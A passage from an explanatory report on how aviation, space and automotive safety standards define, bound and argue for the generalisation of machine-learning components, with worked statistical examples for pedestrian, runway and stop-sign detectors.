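This conflicts with the gap formula, where E_in is the training error alone. A model that has memorised its training data might have 0% error on that data, 8% on the test data and 8% in operation. The gap is then 8 points if E_in is the training error, but zero if E_in is the test error. E_in must mean the training error here, because a gap that cannot reveal memorisation would be of little use.

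Yet the narrow reading fails in another objective. Under LM-08, developers measure a model's bias (error from being too simple) as the mean of E_in, and its variance (sensitivity to the particular training set) as the statistical variance of E_in. A table of memorised training images would score zero on both measures, whatever images it stores, even though it is extremely sensitive to its training set. Only errors on data kept out of training can reveal this sensitivity, so E_in must have the wider meaning here.

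#### The same distribution, or operation

The glossary and the formula also give different results when the training data do not match operation. Suppose the developers of the runway detector collected images only on clear days, and the model misses 1% of runways both in those images and in new images from clear days. The model generalises very well under the glossary definition, which ignores its behaviour in fog. But if 10% of approaches are in fog and the model misses 20% of runways there, it misses 2.9% overall, and the gap under the formula is 2.9% − 1%, or 1.9 percentage points. The two definitions agree only if the training data represent the operating conditions. EASA covers this in a separate objective on data, and a developer who quotes the glossary definition without that objective promises very little about performance in operation.

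According to the glossary, data collected at a different time from the training data are "likely to be out of distribution". Operational data always come later than training data, so on a strict reading the definition of generalisation might rarely apply to a model in service. The agency surely does not intend this, and experiments are needed to determine how much such differences matter in practice. ECSS sets a similar limit, hoping that AI can respond well to behaviour it did not encounter in training, but only "within the training domain".

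#### Algorithm, model or system

The glossary attributes generalisation to the learning algorithm, while the formula measures it for one trained model. An LM-04 bound combines the two, because it limits a model's generalisation gap with a probability taken over the training sets that developers might have drawn. That probability therefore describes the training procedure, not the particular model.

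ISO's specification for cars may add AI systems as a third kind of thing that can generalise. In its scope, it attributes safety-related properties to AI systems, which include the ordinary code around a model. If generalisation is one of those properties, a manufacturer could claim that a detector and a filter that rejects dark images generalise together, even if the detector alone does badly in the dark.

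#### Thresholds come from somewhere else

Testing whether a model "performs well" requires a numerical target. EASA leaves acceptable levels to the developer and notes that they generally depend on the use. One MLEAP application uses a model to detect lightning damage and dents in photographs of aircraft. The EASA slides give its target accuracy as about 90% in one place and above 95% in another.

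ECSS offers a rule of thumb for the F1 score, though it stresses that the right level depends on the application. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported pedestrians who are real) and recall (the share of real pedestrians that the model reports). A score above 0.9 counts as very good, and developers should discard anything below 0.8. But a detector with no false alarms that misses 18% of pedestrians has an F1 score of 2 × 1 × 0.82 / 1.82, which is just over 0.9. That miss rate may be acceptable for sorting satellite images, but it is far too high for emergency braking.

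ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on designing metrics and thresholds. However, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the specification assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, engineers have not done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions while a person stays ready to take over.

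*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such numbers might look like. It derives requirements from robustness, reliability and fairness for a module that decides whether a car is on a road where its driver may let go of the wheel. For reliability, at least 99% of the module's classifications must be correct by day and night, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. This requirement is in effect a claim about generalisation, although the paper does not include generalisation among the properties from which it derives requirements.

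These two limits differ greatly. Another requirement is that the module compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If it also classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and an accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 mistakes, while the other limit allows one. Perhaps the second limit counts a run of consecutive mistakes as a single event. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the numbers only as a proof of concept, but the example shows that a threshold also needs a unit.

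### Robustness, stability and unfamiliar inputs

Generalisation is easy to confuse with other properties that also concern new inputs. EASA gives them separate objectives:

| Objective | Property | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Analyse the effects of altered training data, different random starts and other settings |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Add small disturbances such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain |
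| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model | Try adverse inputs, including rare, out-of-distribution and deliberately misleading ones |
| LM-14 | Generalisation | Use the test data to check the bounds they proposed under LM-04 |

A trivial detector that reports "no pedestrian" for every image, whatever its training data, can pass all four objectives. Its output never changes, so the algorithm and the model are perfectly stable, and adverse inputs do not make it worse. If 1% of images contain a pedestrian in both training and operation, its error is 1% in both and its generalisation gap is zero. Two other objectives are needed to rule it out, LM-09 on test performance and LM-10 on whether the model meets its requirements.

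A model can also generalise well without being robust. An attacker may find a pattern of tiny pixel changes that makes a good detector miss a pedestrian. Such patterns practically never arise by chance, so they have no visible effect on the average error.

A model can also tolerate disturbed inputs and still generalise poorly. Skoglund and colleagues studied a model that estimates the remaining charge of a car battery, and corrupted its sensor inputs to see how it would fail. An estimator could handle every such corruption and still misjudge the charge of old batteries in winter, if its training data came from new batteries at room temperature.

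EASA lists snow and fog inside the operational design domain as adverse conditions for LM-13, but foggy images also count towards the expected operational error. Treating them both ways is sensible because an average can hide failures in rare conditions. If fog occurs in one approach in a thousand and the detector misses half the runways in it, fog adds only 0.05 percentage points to the average error, whereas a separate test in fog would show the 50% miss rate.

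Sources differ in how they use the terms generalisation, robustness and stability. EASA's glossary defines robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable ...", and EASA then divides the robustness objectives into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions. This makes generalisation part of robustness, whereas the MLEAP slides assign the two to separate research tasks. ECSS cites a definition of robustness that covers "abnormal or unknown inputs". Any new image is unknown in some sense, so this definition could also cover generalisation. Skoglund and colleagues describe cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on different parts of their data, as a check that the model is robust to different training sets. In the aviation guidance, this property would be called stability of the learning algorithm.

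Definitions of stability also differ. An ISO/IEC draft for the third part of a series on the robustness of neural networks defines stability as an AI system's ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". The aviation definition allows the output to change by less than a chosen amount. If sensor noise shifts a charge estimate from 50.0% to 50.1%, the estimator can satisfy the aviation definition with a tolerance of half a percentage point, but it fails a literal reading of the ISO/IEC draft.

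Developers also have to distinguish data that are out of distribution from data that are outside the operational design domain. Suppose the domain covers altitudes up to 3,000 feet, but all the training images come from below 1,000 feet. An image from 2,000 feet is inside the domain but out of distribution. An image from 4,000 feet is outside the domain, and EASA calls it an outlier. EASA uses "novelty" for data that are within every specified range but would be outside the domain if the developers had specified a parameter they missed. A runway covered in volcanic ash would be a novelty if the developers had specified altitude, light and weather but not the condition of the runway surface.

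Strictly speaking, a single image does not have a distribution. One image taken at 900 feet may be ordinary, but a thousand images all taken at 900 feet are not a fair sample of approaches from every height. A monitor that checks images one at a time could accept all of them without detecting that the mix of heights had changed.

LM-13 calls for tests with out-of-distribution inputs, but an error rate is hard to define for these tests. The safest output for an image from outside the domain is often no answer, so developers have to decide what counts as a correct response before they can score the test.

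## The view that generalisation should be bounded in numbers

Developers of a trained network need a reason to expect good results on images that nobody has tested. If the tested images are a fair random sample of the images in operation, statistical theory gives a proven limit on how far the error rates in testing and in operation are likely to differ. EASA relies on this result in two objectives. Under LM-04, developers provide a bound on the generalisation gap, and under LM-14 they check that bound against the test data.

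The first argument for requiring a bound is that a test score alone does not show how far the true error rate could be from it. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 50 and one that misses 1,000 in 50,000 both have a miss rate of 2%. At 95% confidence, the true rate of the first could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 10.6%, while that of the second is between about 1.9% and 2.1%. A standard that accepted the score alone would treat the evidence for both detectors as equally strong.

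Engineers can also use a numerical bound in the rest of the safety analysis. They combine the failure rates of relays and sensors to estimate how often an accident will happen, and they can't include a network in that estimate if they know only that it generalises well. EASA's slides on the MLEAP research project accordingly describe the guarantees from LM-04 as possible support for the safety case.

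LM-04 belongs to the planning stage, before training. A developer who has promised a gap below two percentage points can turn out to be wrong, and LM-14 can reveal this. Having made the promise, the developer must also decide early how much data to collect.

### What the probability covers

EASA writes a generalisation bound in this form:

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

G is the generalisation gap, ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted risk that the statement is false. The probability is taken over all training sets of a fixed size that the developer might have drawn.

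Suppose ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01. If 1,000 companies each collected their own training set from the same operating conditions and trained a network on it, on average fewer than 10 of the networks would have a gap of two percentage points or more. Any one company has a single network, and its gap is either below two points or not. The 99% (1 − δ) therefore describes how often the method is right that the gap is below two points, like the confidence level in an opinion poll, and not the share of images the network gets right.

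### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound

The derivation is easiest to follow from a function that someone chose before looking at any data. Its error on N independent examples is an average of N yes-or-no results, like the share of heads in N coin tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average strays far from its expected value:

P(|E_in − E_out| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²)

The bound for a single function assumes that the function was chosen without using the examples. Training violates this assumption because the learning algorithm searches for a function that does well on the examples, which favours functions that do well on them by chance. A safe bound therefore has to hold for every function in the family at once. If the family has M functions, the probability that at least one has an error rate on the N examples that differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most M times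 the single-function bound, or 2M·exp(−2Nε²).

A detector with adjustable weights has infinitely many possible settings, which makes M useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, whose 1971 paper EASA cites, solved this by counting patterns of answers instead of settings. They compared a function's error on the N training examples with its error on an imaginary second sample of the same size. Two functions that give the same answers on all 2N examples have the same errors on both samples, so they count as one pattern.

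In principle there are 2^(2N) patterns. A family with VC dimension d, however, can produce at most (2eN/d)^d of them once the sample is large enough, where e is about 2.718. With d = 1,000 and N = 1 million, the number drops from about 10^602,060 to at most about 10^3,735. This is still enormous, but the bound depends only on its logarithm. Putting the count in place of M and solving for ε leads to a bound of the kind that EASA gives:

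G < √((d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N)

| VC dimension d | Training examples N | Bound at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.09 |
| 3,781 (the linear pedestrian detector) | 1 million | 0.15 |
| 3,781 | 470 million | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 100 million | 0.55 |

The last row is closest to a modern network, whose VC dimension is usually at least on the order of its number of weights. Statisticians call a bound of 0.55 vacuous, because a detector with 1% error in training could have 56% error in operation, which is worse than tossing a coin. EASA's formula is also slightly optimistic. The usual textbook version has an extra d in the numerator and log(4/δ) instead of log(1/δ), which raises the bound from 0.55 to 0.63. The formula shows clearly that more data lowers the bound and more complexity raises it, but developers should check the constants before using it in a safety argument.

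The bound is loose because it has to hold for every function in the model family, including those gradient descent would never reach, and for any distribution of inputs. A company can therefore calculate it before training anything, but will install only one of those functions.

### Testing one finished model

Once training is over, the company can freeze the model and test it on data that played no part in its development. There is then only one function to cover, so M is 1 and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly:

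ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

With 10,000 independent tests and 99% confidence, the margin is √(5.30/20,000), or about 0.016. A detector that misses 2% of the test pedestrians therefore has a true miss rate of at most about 3.6%, regardless of how many weights it has. The model is held fixed and the probability is over the test sets that the company might have drawn, so this bound suits a claim about one trained model much better than the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound does.

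EASA accepts this route until sharper training bounds are available, and notes that it requires a large test set in addition to the training set. The Hoeffding margin limits the difference between test error and operating error, whereas EASA measures the gap from training error. If the bound for LM-04 comes from the test data, checking it on the same data for LM-14 is circular. A developer can avoid this by fixing the number of tests, the margin and the highest acceptable test error in advance, so that the model can still fail the test.

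Small margins are expensive, because halving the margin takes four times as many tests. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of MLEAP, calculates that a margin of 0.0001 at 99% confidence needs 265 million test samples. (A footnote there says that a margin of 0.01 at 90% confidence needs almost 50,000, but the report's own formula gives about 15,000.)

#### Very low error rates

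Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which results vary as much as possible. If mistakes are very rare, developers can get a much tighter bound by counting them. A model with error rate p passes N independent tests without a mistake with probability (1 − p)^N. If that probability is below 5%, passing every test is good evidence that the error rate is lower than p. The probability falls to 5% at N ≈ 3/p, so N tests without a mistake support an error rate of at most about 3/N at 95% confidence.

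To support an error rate of one in ten million, a company needs about 30 million independent tests without a mistake, or about 47 million if one mistake occurs. Using Hoeffding's inequality, it would need more than 180 trillion.

Even after 30 million clean tests, there is a 5% risk that a model with a worse failure rate has passed, which looks odd beside a target of one in ten million. Reducing this risk, δ, to one in ten million takes only about five times as many clean tests, or about 160 million.

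#### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent, but camera images rarely are. Suppose a company tests its runway detector on 10,000 images, 100 from each of 100 landing approaches. If the sun shines into the camera on one approach, the detector may fail on all 100 images from it. In the worst case, the company effectively has only 100 independent results, and the margin at 99% confidence is 0.16 instead of 0.016.

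The remedy is to count approaches instead of images, and to collect fewer images from more flights. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because errors may also be correlated across 10,000 approaches to the same five airports. Developers have to argue for which unit to treat as independent, since no formula can determine it.

#### Using the test set twice

In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) allow several models to be tested on the same test set, but warn that this can invalidate the guarantees if it is not carefully controlled.

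If a company tests 100 finished detectors on the same 10,000 images and keeps the best, M is 100 and the margin rises only from 0.016 to 0.022. The margin rises much more if the company looks at each exact score before designing the next detector. Each round has 10,001 possible scores, and each could lead to a different design, so after ten rounds the bound has to cover about 10^36 possible detectors and the margin is about 0.07.

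An independent assessor can prevent most of this by withholding the images and reporting only "pass" or "fail". If the company stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so the answers could have led to only one sequence of designs. Only ten detectors are possible, and the margin stays just below 0.02.

EASA's MLEAP report is too pessimistic about a held-out-data bound by Kawaguchi and colleagues. The report counts every network that the developers' settings allow, which is an infinite number, and so rejects the bound as useless in practice. But the theorem, as the report states it, only requires a set of models that does not depend on the held-out data, and a single finished network is such a set.

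### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

Researchers have also tried to tighten the bounds that use training data, mainly by taking account of which functions training is likely to pick.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which is another way of describing a statement with a δ and an ε. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the developer replaces the single set of weights with a cloud of similar ones. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a first cloud, the prior. Training produces a second, the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the second is from the first. In McAllester's version, the average error of networks drawn from the posterior is at most their average training error plus

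√((KL + ln(1/δ) + (5/2)·ln N + 8) / (2N − 1))

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.07 if the KL divergence is 500 and 0.20 if it is 5,000. A network with millions of weights can therefore have a useful bound if training did not have to move those weights far.

For safety work, the drawback of a PAC-Bayes bound is that it covers the average error over a distribution of weights, as if the car drew new weights at random for each image. A real car uses one fixed set of weights, and applying the bound to that set requires a further argument.

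Compression bounds work by making M finite. If the linear pedestrian detector stores each of its 3,781 numbers in 8 bits, there are 2^30,248 possible detectors. With a million training windows and δ = 0.01, simple counting gives a bound of 0.10, compared with 0.15 from EASA's formula. For a large network, researchers look for a much smaller one that behaves almost identically. The bound applies to the compressed network, so it is most useful when the product uses that network.

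### What the aviation projects found

EASA's first joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software, ended in March 2020 and used a camera-based landing aid as its example. According to EASA, the study found that generalisation bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA still kept LM-04 because it thought sharper bounds might be developed.

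The second study, by Cima and colleagues, covers a system that detects other aircraft. It says that for any performance guarantee, it is essential to check that incoming data match the expected distribution. A bound therefore stays valid in use only if a monitor in the aircraft makes this check.

The MLEAP project then calculated the bounds for real networks. It ran from 2022 to 2024 with €1.475 million from the European Union, and its members were Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They first trained six networks, with between 0.6 and 22.5 million weights each, to sort small greyscale images of clothing into ten types. The images came from the FashionMNIST data set, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

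The bounds in this experiment limit the gap in cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. A network that gives all ten types equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so a bound higher than 2.3 on the gap is useless. The measured gaps were at most 0.4. The table shows results for five of the bounds at 95% confidence, each named after the mathematicians who proved it. The middle three are PAC-Bayes bounds.

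| Bound | Six networks before training | Six networks after training | Smaller network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Zhang | 136 to 62,218 | 1.8 to 147 | 6.4 |
| Catoni | 21 to 829 | 9.8 to 67 | 0.8 |
| McAllester | 4 to 28 | 1.2 to 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 1,023 to 6,438 | 3 to 49 | 3.6 |
| Hardt and colleagues | 1.8 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 0.54 |

Before training, the consortium had to assume worst-case weight sizes. After training, it could use the actual values, which helped greatly but not enough.

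The last column comes from an attempt to design a network with a low bound. The consortium cut a convolutional network down to 424,810 weights. (According to the text of the MLEAP report, the original was the network with about 8.3 million weights, but the report's comparison figures match the one with 1.5 million.) Catoni's bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8. Together with a training loss of about 0.2, this limits the true loss to about 1, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of 37% on average. The bound in the bottom row is lower, at 0.54, but its theorem assumes a convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is not convex.

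The smaller network had a better bound but performed worse, with test accuracy falling from 91% to 89% and test loss rising from 0.23 to 0.29. Its measured gap was only 0.05, so even the improved bound was 16 times too large. A regulator who rewarded low bounds would have rewarded the worse network. The bounds were also a poor guide to design. Among the fully connected networks, the one with the fewest layers had the lowest bound, but one with 11 layers did best in validation.

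In another test in the same report, the consortium enlarged the training set to as many as a million images by slightly rotating and shifting the originals. The test loss was lowest at 100,000 images and then rose. Putting N = 1 million into a bound would overstate the amount of data, because the altered copies are not independent examples.

#### A bound that passed its check

The most troubling result comes from an Airbus model that transcribes air traffic control radio. It got 11.4% of words wrong on recordings from French airports, close to the target of 10%, but 91% wrong on recordings with other accents and from other airports. The bounds that the consortium calculated before and after training were all vacuous. The loss on the test data was below the bound, so the model met LM-14 even though it generalised very badly.

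This result is inevitable when the bound is loose enough. For example, a test can never disprove a claim that the error will stay below 100%. EASA could close this loophole by requiring ε to be small enough for the safety assessment before the developer checks the bound. The test set would also have to be large enough to detect a violation of the bound. With 10,000 independent images and a margin of 0.016, a developer cannot confirm that the gap is less than 0.01.

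#### Where the bounds were tight

*MLEAP*, the project summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, reports that some bounds were precise for moderately sized networks in the aviation applications, but that the results for deep networks were inconclusive. According to EASA's slides, the good cases combined a small network with a large amount of data.

One of the applications, a collision avoidance system for drones, fits that description. Its 45 networks, each with six hidden layers, replace lookup tables that have about 600 million possible inputs. But because the tables are finite, developers could compare the networks' answers with every entry, which would make a statistical bound unnecessary for those inputs. The bound is more useful for small networks whose possible inputs developers can't list in full.

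Galibert and colleagues conclude that bounds need support from other evidence, such as hypothesis tests, simulation and an analysis of the remaining errors.

### Newer bounds and how tight they are

Training bounds have improved since then. According to *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), the strongest computable bounds for deep networks have mostly come from PAC-Bayes and compression. The paper also cites a 2025 result by Than and Phan, who obtained non-vacuous bounds for trained networks without compressing them or adding random noise. Their bounds therefore apply to the network used in the product rather than to a distribution of networks.

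*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports results for handwritten digit recognition, with 60,000 training images and networks of up to 4.2 million weights. For deep convolutional networks, it certifies with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 8.8% to 9.4%. This is real progress, because older kinds of bound often exceed 100% for networks of this size. But the measured test error was 0.8% to 1.0%, about a tenth of the certified figure.

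The same 10,000 test images support a much stronger claim with far simpler mathematics. For a network with 1.0% test error, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true error to about 2.4% at the same confidence. An exact binomial calculation, which accounts for mistakes being rare, lowers this limit to about 1.2%. A company with plenty of spare labelled data therefore has little reason to base its safety claim on a training bound. Such bounds are more useful when data are too scarce to hold back a large test set, or when the company has to choose an architecture before training.

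### From error rates to hazard rates

A generalisation bound matters for safety only if it can be related to the risk of accidents. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes relating it to the tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which a dangerous situation may occur. Developers would train a classifier, measure its error in controlled experiments and calculate a generalisation bound. If the bound was too high, they would add data and repeat the process. Otherwise, they would use the bound in the hazard analysis, much as they use the failure rate of a hardware part.

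A numerical bound on generalisation is more than the car industry asks of ordinary software. ISO 26262 specifies how rigorous the development process must be but does not require an estimate of the probability of a software failure. Kaindl and Kramer therefore suggest that a learned component might one day have a better safety case than conventional code. Their paper sets out a vision and has no worked example.

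A classifier's error rate is measured per image, but a hazard rate is measured per hour. A classifier that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour, so with one error in ten million images, it makes a mistake about every 278 hours. Aviation normally allows a "hazardous" failure no more than once in about ten million flight hours. If every mistake caused such a failure, even this classifier would fail about 36,000 times too often.

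Most of a pedestrian detector's mistakes are harmless, because nothing is in the way or the next image corrects them. Kaindl and Kramer distinguish an error, which is a wrong answer, from a failure, which they define as a complete loss of the component's ability to do its job. The distinction is needed, but their definition of failure is too narrow here, because one missed pedestrian can be fatal even when the component otherwise works perfectly.

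The dangerous encounter is a better unit. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in 1,000 hours, the braking system misses 1 in 100 of these encounters, and the driver fails to react in 1 in 10 of those the system misses. The accident rate is then 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one per million hours. The last factor has to be the driver's failure rate in the encounters the system misses, because the driver may well overlook the same people as the camera, for example at dusk.

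Counting encounters also makes the amount of testing required far more manageable. To show at 95% confidence that the system misses at most 1 encounter in 100, a company needs about 300 independent encounters without a miss. A risk reduction factor of 150, like that of the pressure valve, requires about 450, and the strictest figure in SIL 4 requires about 300,000. Staging 450 realistic encounters on a test track is plausible, but staging 300,000 would be very hard.

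Kaindl and Kramer see another problem in their procedure. If the bound is disappointing, developers should add data that includes difficult cases, but picking those cases by hand changes the distribution on which the bound depends. A company can avoid this by adding them only to the training data and testing on a separate random sample.

A system can have a low average error over that sample and still fail often in rare conditions, so developers can calculate a separate bound for each condition, such as fog or low sun. With 20 conditions and 10,000 independent tests in each, every bound has a margin of about 0.02, and all 20 hold at once with 99% confidence. This takes 200,000 tests and covers only the conditions that developers listed.

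## The view that generalisation should be argued from coverage of operating conditions

No calculation can show that a set of test images fairly represents what a car will meet in service. Someone has to argue that the roads, weather and people in the images, and the camera that took them, are similar enough to those in service. Supporters of assurance arguments see this as a reason to put the argument first. They treat "the model generalises" as one claim among several, and expect developers to support it by showing that the data and tests cover the operating conditions.

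### Why supporters want more than a failure rate

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a detailed version of the case. He starts from a safety contract, which lists assumptions about the inputs and guarantees about the outputs. For a pedestrian detector, one assumption might be that the lens is clean, and one guarantee that the detector finds each pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. No realistic model keeps such a contract for every input, so Burton asks for a high enough probability:

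P(guarantees hold | assumptions hold) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, for example 0.99. The probability depends on how often each input occurs in operation, and Burton considers it impossible to describe that distribution perfectly for anything as complex as automated driving. What developers can measure is the share of tests that the system fails, which gives every test equal weight. Burton calls the step from the measured share to the real probability a "leap of faith", and wants developers to make it as small as possible with four kinds of evidence:

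- the measured failure rate of the whole system
- tests for particular weaknesses in the model, such as errors that cluster or a lack of robustness
- the share of errors that other safeguards catch during operation
- design measures, such as better training data or a more suitable architecture

A bound on the model's error rate is only part of the evidence that a system is safe. Suppose the model misses 2% of pedestrians and a radar check catches 60% of those misses. The system then misses 0.8%, which may be acceptable even though 2% is not.

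Burton also wants developers to trace errors to their causes. In his example analysis of a pedestrian detector, a lack of generalisation is one of several possible reasons for missed pedestrians. He attributes it partly to underspecification, an incomplete description of the task. During design, developers can address it by balancing the training set and measuring how much of the operational design domain the data cover. During operation, the car can compare the camera's output with data from another sensor. Engineers could not identify these fixes from the error rate alone.

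### How ISO/PAS 8800 builds the argument

Burton hoped that ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, would refer to a causal model of this kind. In the published version, ISO proposes such a model for the sources of functional insufficiencies and uses it to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. The argument is specific to each project. The stop sign detector that Hawkins worked through for BSI, the British standards body, shows what developers do at each step.

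#### Inputs and safety requirements

Under clause 9, developers refine the description of the input space. Hawkins divides it into a semantic part, such as roads, weather and lighting, and a syntactic part, such as the size and resolution of the images. Developers then derive AI safety requirements that limit output insufficiencies, which for this detector are missed, false and misplaced signs. Developers must trace each requirement either to something outside the AI system, such as a safety requirement for the vehicle, or to a possible cause of an insufficiency. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO also recommends using insufficiencies found in operation, so developers can add requirements after the car is on sale.

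Hawkins combines his three requirements on missed, false and misplaced signs into one number. The detector's mean average precision must be at least 0.90. This score is high if the detector finds most signs with few false alarms, and it counts a detection only if the predicted box overlaps the true one well enough. A second requirement is that the score must hold across these conditions:

| Feature | Levels |
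|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

Hawkins stresses that developers must justify the threshold, and an average precision of 0.90 looks too low. Suppose every test image shows a stop sign within 80 metres, and a detector finds 92% of the signs with no false alarms. It passes with an average precision of 0.92, but fails the original safety requirement to detect the sign in 95% of such frames.

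#### Gaps in the data

Clause 11 restores some of the traceability of conventional software, because developers can trace a set of foggy images to the requirement that the detector work in fog. ISO requires them to analyse each dataset for gaps, find the root causes, and determine whether a gap could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes this as a general shift of attention from the implementation to the data and tools.

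Hawkins sets requirements for the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of the data. The data consists of about 52,000 images covering 43 classes of sign. The images come from German roads, but the vehicle is meant for the UK. When the developers check the data, they find and remove signs that do not exist in the UK. They merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard some of the many speed limit signs. They also find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

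The completeness requirement calls for samples of every viable combination of the features in the table. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if each has to appear with all 43 classes of sign, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations will not be viable, but the only shortfall Hawkins reports under this requirement is the heavy rain, which is hard to believe if the developers checked every combination. A more realistic goal is to cover every pair of levels, such as darkness with heavy fog, because there are only 183 pairs. The data may then lack some combinations of three, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, which is one of the combinations Hawkins adds to the verification data after discussions with experts.

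The developers also deliberately choose data that differ from operation. The training set has roughly equal numbers of each sign, and the verification set has extra images from the extremes of each range. This makes weaknesses easier to find, but the overall score on the verification set therefore does not estimate the error rate on the road. To estimate that rate, developers have to measure the error in each condition and weight it by how often the condition occurs.

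#### Tests of the component and the system

Under clause 12, developers test the AI components in isolation where possible, then the integrated AI system, and finally the AI system as part of the vehicle. Each component test needs pass/fail criteria. The methods for choosing test cases come from ISO 26262 and include boundary values, educated guesses about likely errors, and equivalence classes (groups of inputs that one test can represent).

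In the stop sign example, people who did not develop the model assemble the verification data. Hawkins then uses DeepCert, which combines tests with formal verification, to measure how much artificial haze the chosen model tolerates. The model meets the required score up to a haze level of 0.5.

This may not be enough, because the requirement includes heavy fog. ISO requires developers to tell the vehicle team if the AI system meets its requirements in only part of the input space, and Hawkins mentions that the two sides might agree to limit operation to a certain level of fog. Someone would then have to work out how many metres of visibility a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to, and the car would have to detect when the fog is thicker. Hawkins also wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but his example includes no measurements of human drivers.

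Clause 8 covers the argument that joins these pieces, including the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Clause 14 adds periodic re-evaluation while the cars are in use.

### The pedestrian detector, condition by condition

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, has a suitable top claim: within the operational design domain, the detector satisfies the safety requirements that the system's designers gave it.

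Suppose the requirement is to miss at most 1 in 100 encounters with a pedestrian in each listed condition. With invented numbers, the central part of the argument might look like this:

| Condition | Data requirement | Share of encounters | Missed in tests | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | All ages, with bags and pushchairs | 70% | 2 of 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Night, lit street | Dark clothing, oncoming headlights | 20% | 4 of 1,000 | 0.9% |
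| Low sun | Sun close to the centre of the image | 6% | 1 of 600 | 0.8% |
| Heavy rain | Drops on the windscreen, by day and night | 4% | 3 of 300 | 2.6% |

If the company pools all the tests, the miss rate is 10 in 2,900 encounters, or 0.34%, with an upper limit of about 0.6%. Weighting the conditions by their share of encounters lowers the estimate to 0.27%. Both estimates are well within the target, but the detector has not met the requirement in heavy rain.

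The measured miss rate in the rain is exactly 1%, and more tests there will help only if the true rate is below 1%. The company could instead collect more rain images and retrain the model, which would require new tests. It could also add a radar check or reduce the car's speed in heavy rain.

Doubts would remain even if all four rows passed. The shares may come from a single city, some of the rain may be simulated, and nobody has listed snow or pedestrians hidden behind large umbrellas.

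### Assurance claim points

An assurance claim point marks a step in the main argument that a product is safe and leads to a separate, smaller argument for why that step deserves confidence. Annex B of ISO/PAS 8800, which is an example and not a requirement, uses these points in an argument for supervised learning. The August 2024 draft gives three examples, labelled ACP-A2 for an assumption, ACP-S1 for an inference and ACP-E5 for an item of evidence.

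The technique is older than the specification. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) applies it to an argument in which five claims support the safety contract: the safety requirements are complete, the data are good enough, the design is capable of the task, the tests show the required performance, and the company can deal with weaknesses that emerge in operation. At each claim point, the writers of the argument must justify the step, identify the remaining uncertainties, and show they are too small to cause concern.

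For the pedestrian detector, one assumption is that 4% of encounters happen in heavy rain. Weather records and traffic counts could support this figure, but it might be wrong. If the true share were 12%, the weighted miss rate would rise only from 0.27% to 0.33%, so the company can accept this uncertainty.

The rain tests have a more serious problem. Suppose half of the 300 encounters used simulated rain and all three misses happened in real rain. The miss rate in real rain would then be 3 in 150, or 2%, but including the simulated encounters would halve the reported rate to 1%.

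The inference from four conditions to the whole operational design domain is the hardest step to support. It depends on the list of conditions being complete, and more tests in the same four conditions do not help show that it is.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* includes a similar analysis of a pedestrian detector. One doubt is that nobody can fully define what counts as a pedestrian. A suggested remedy is to simplify the requirement so that the car must detect all obstacles, human or not. This is the best use of claim points, because the company responds to a weak step in the argument by changing the product instead of adding more text.

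### AMLAS, UL 4600 and ISO 21448

#### AMLAS

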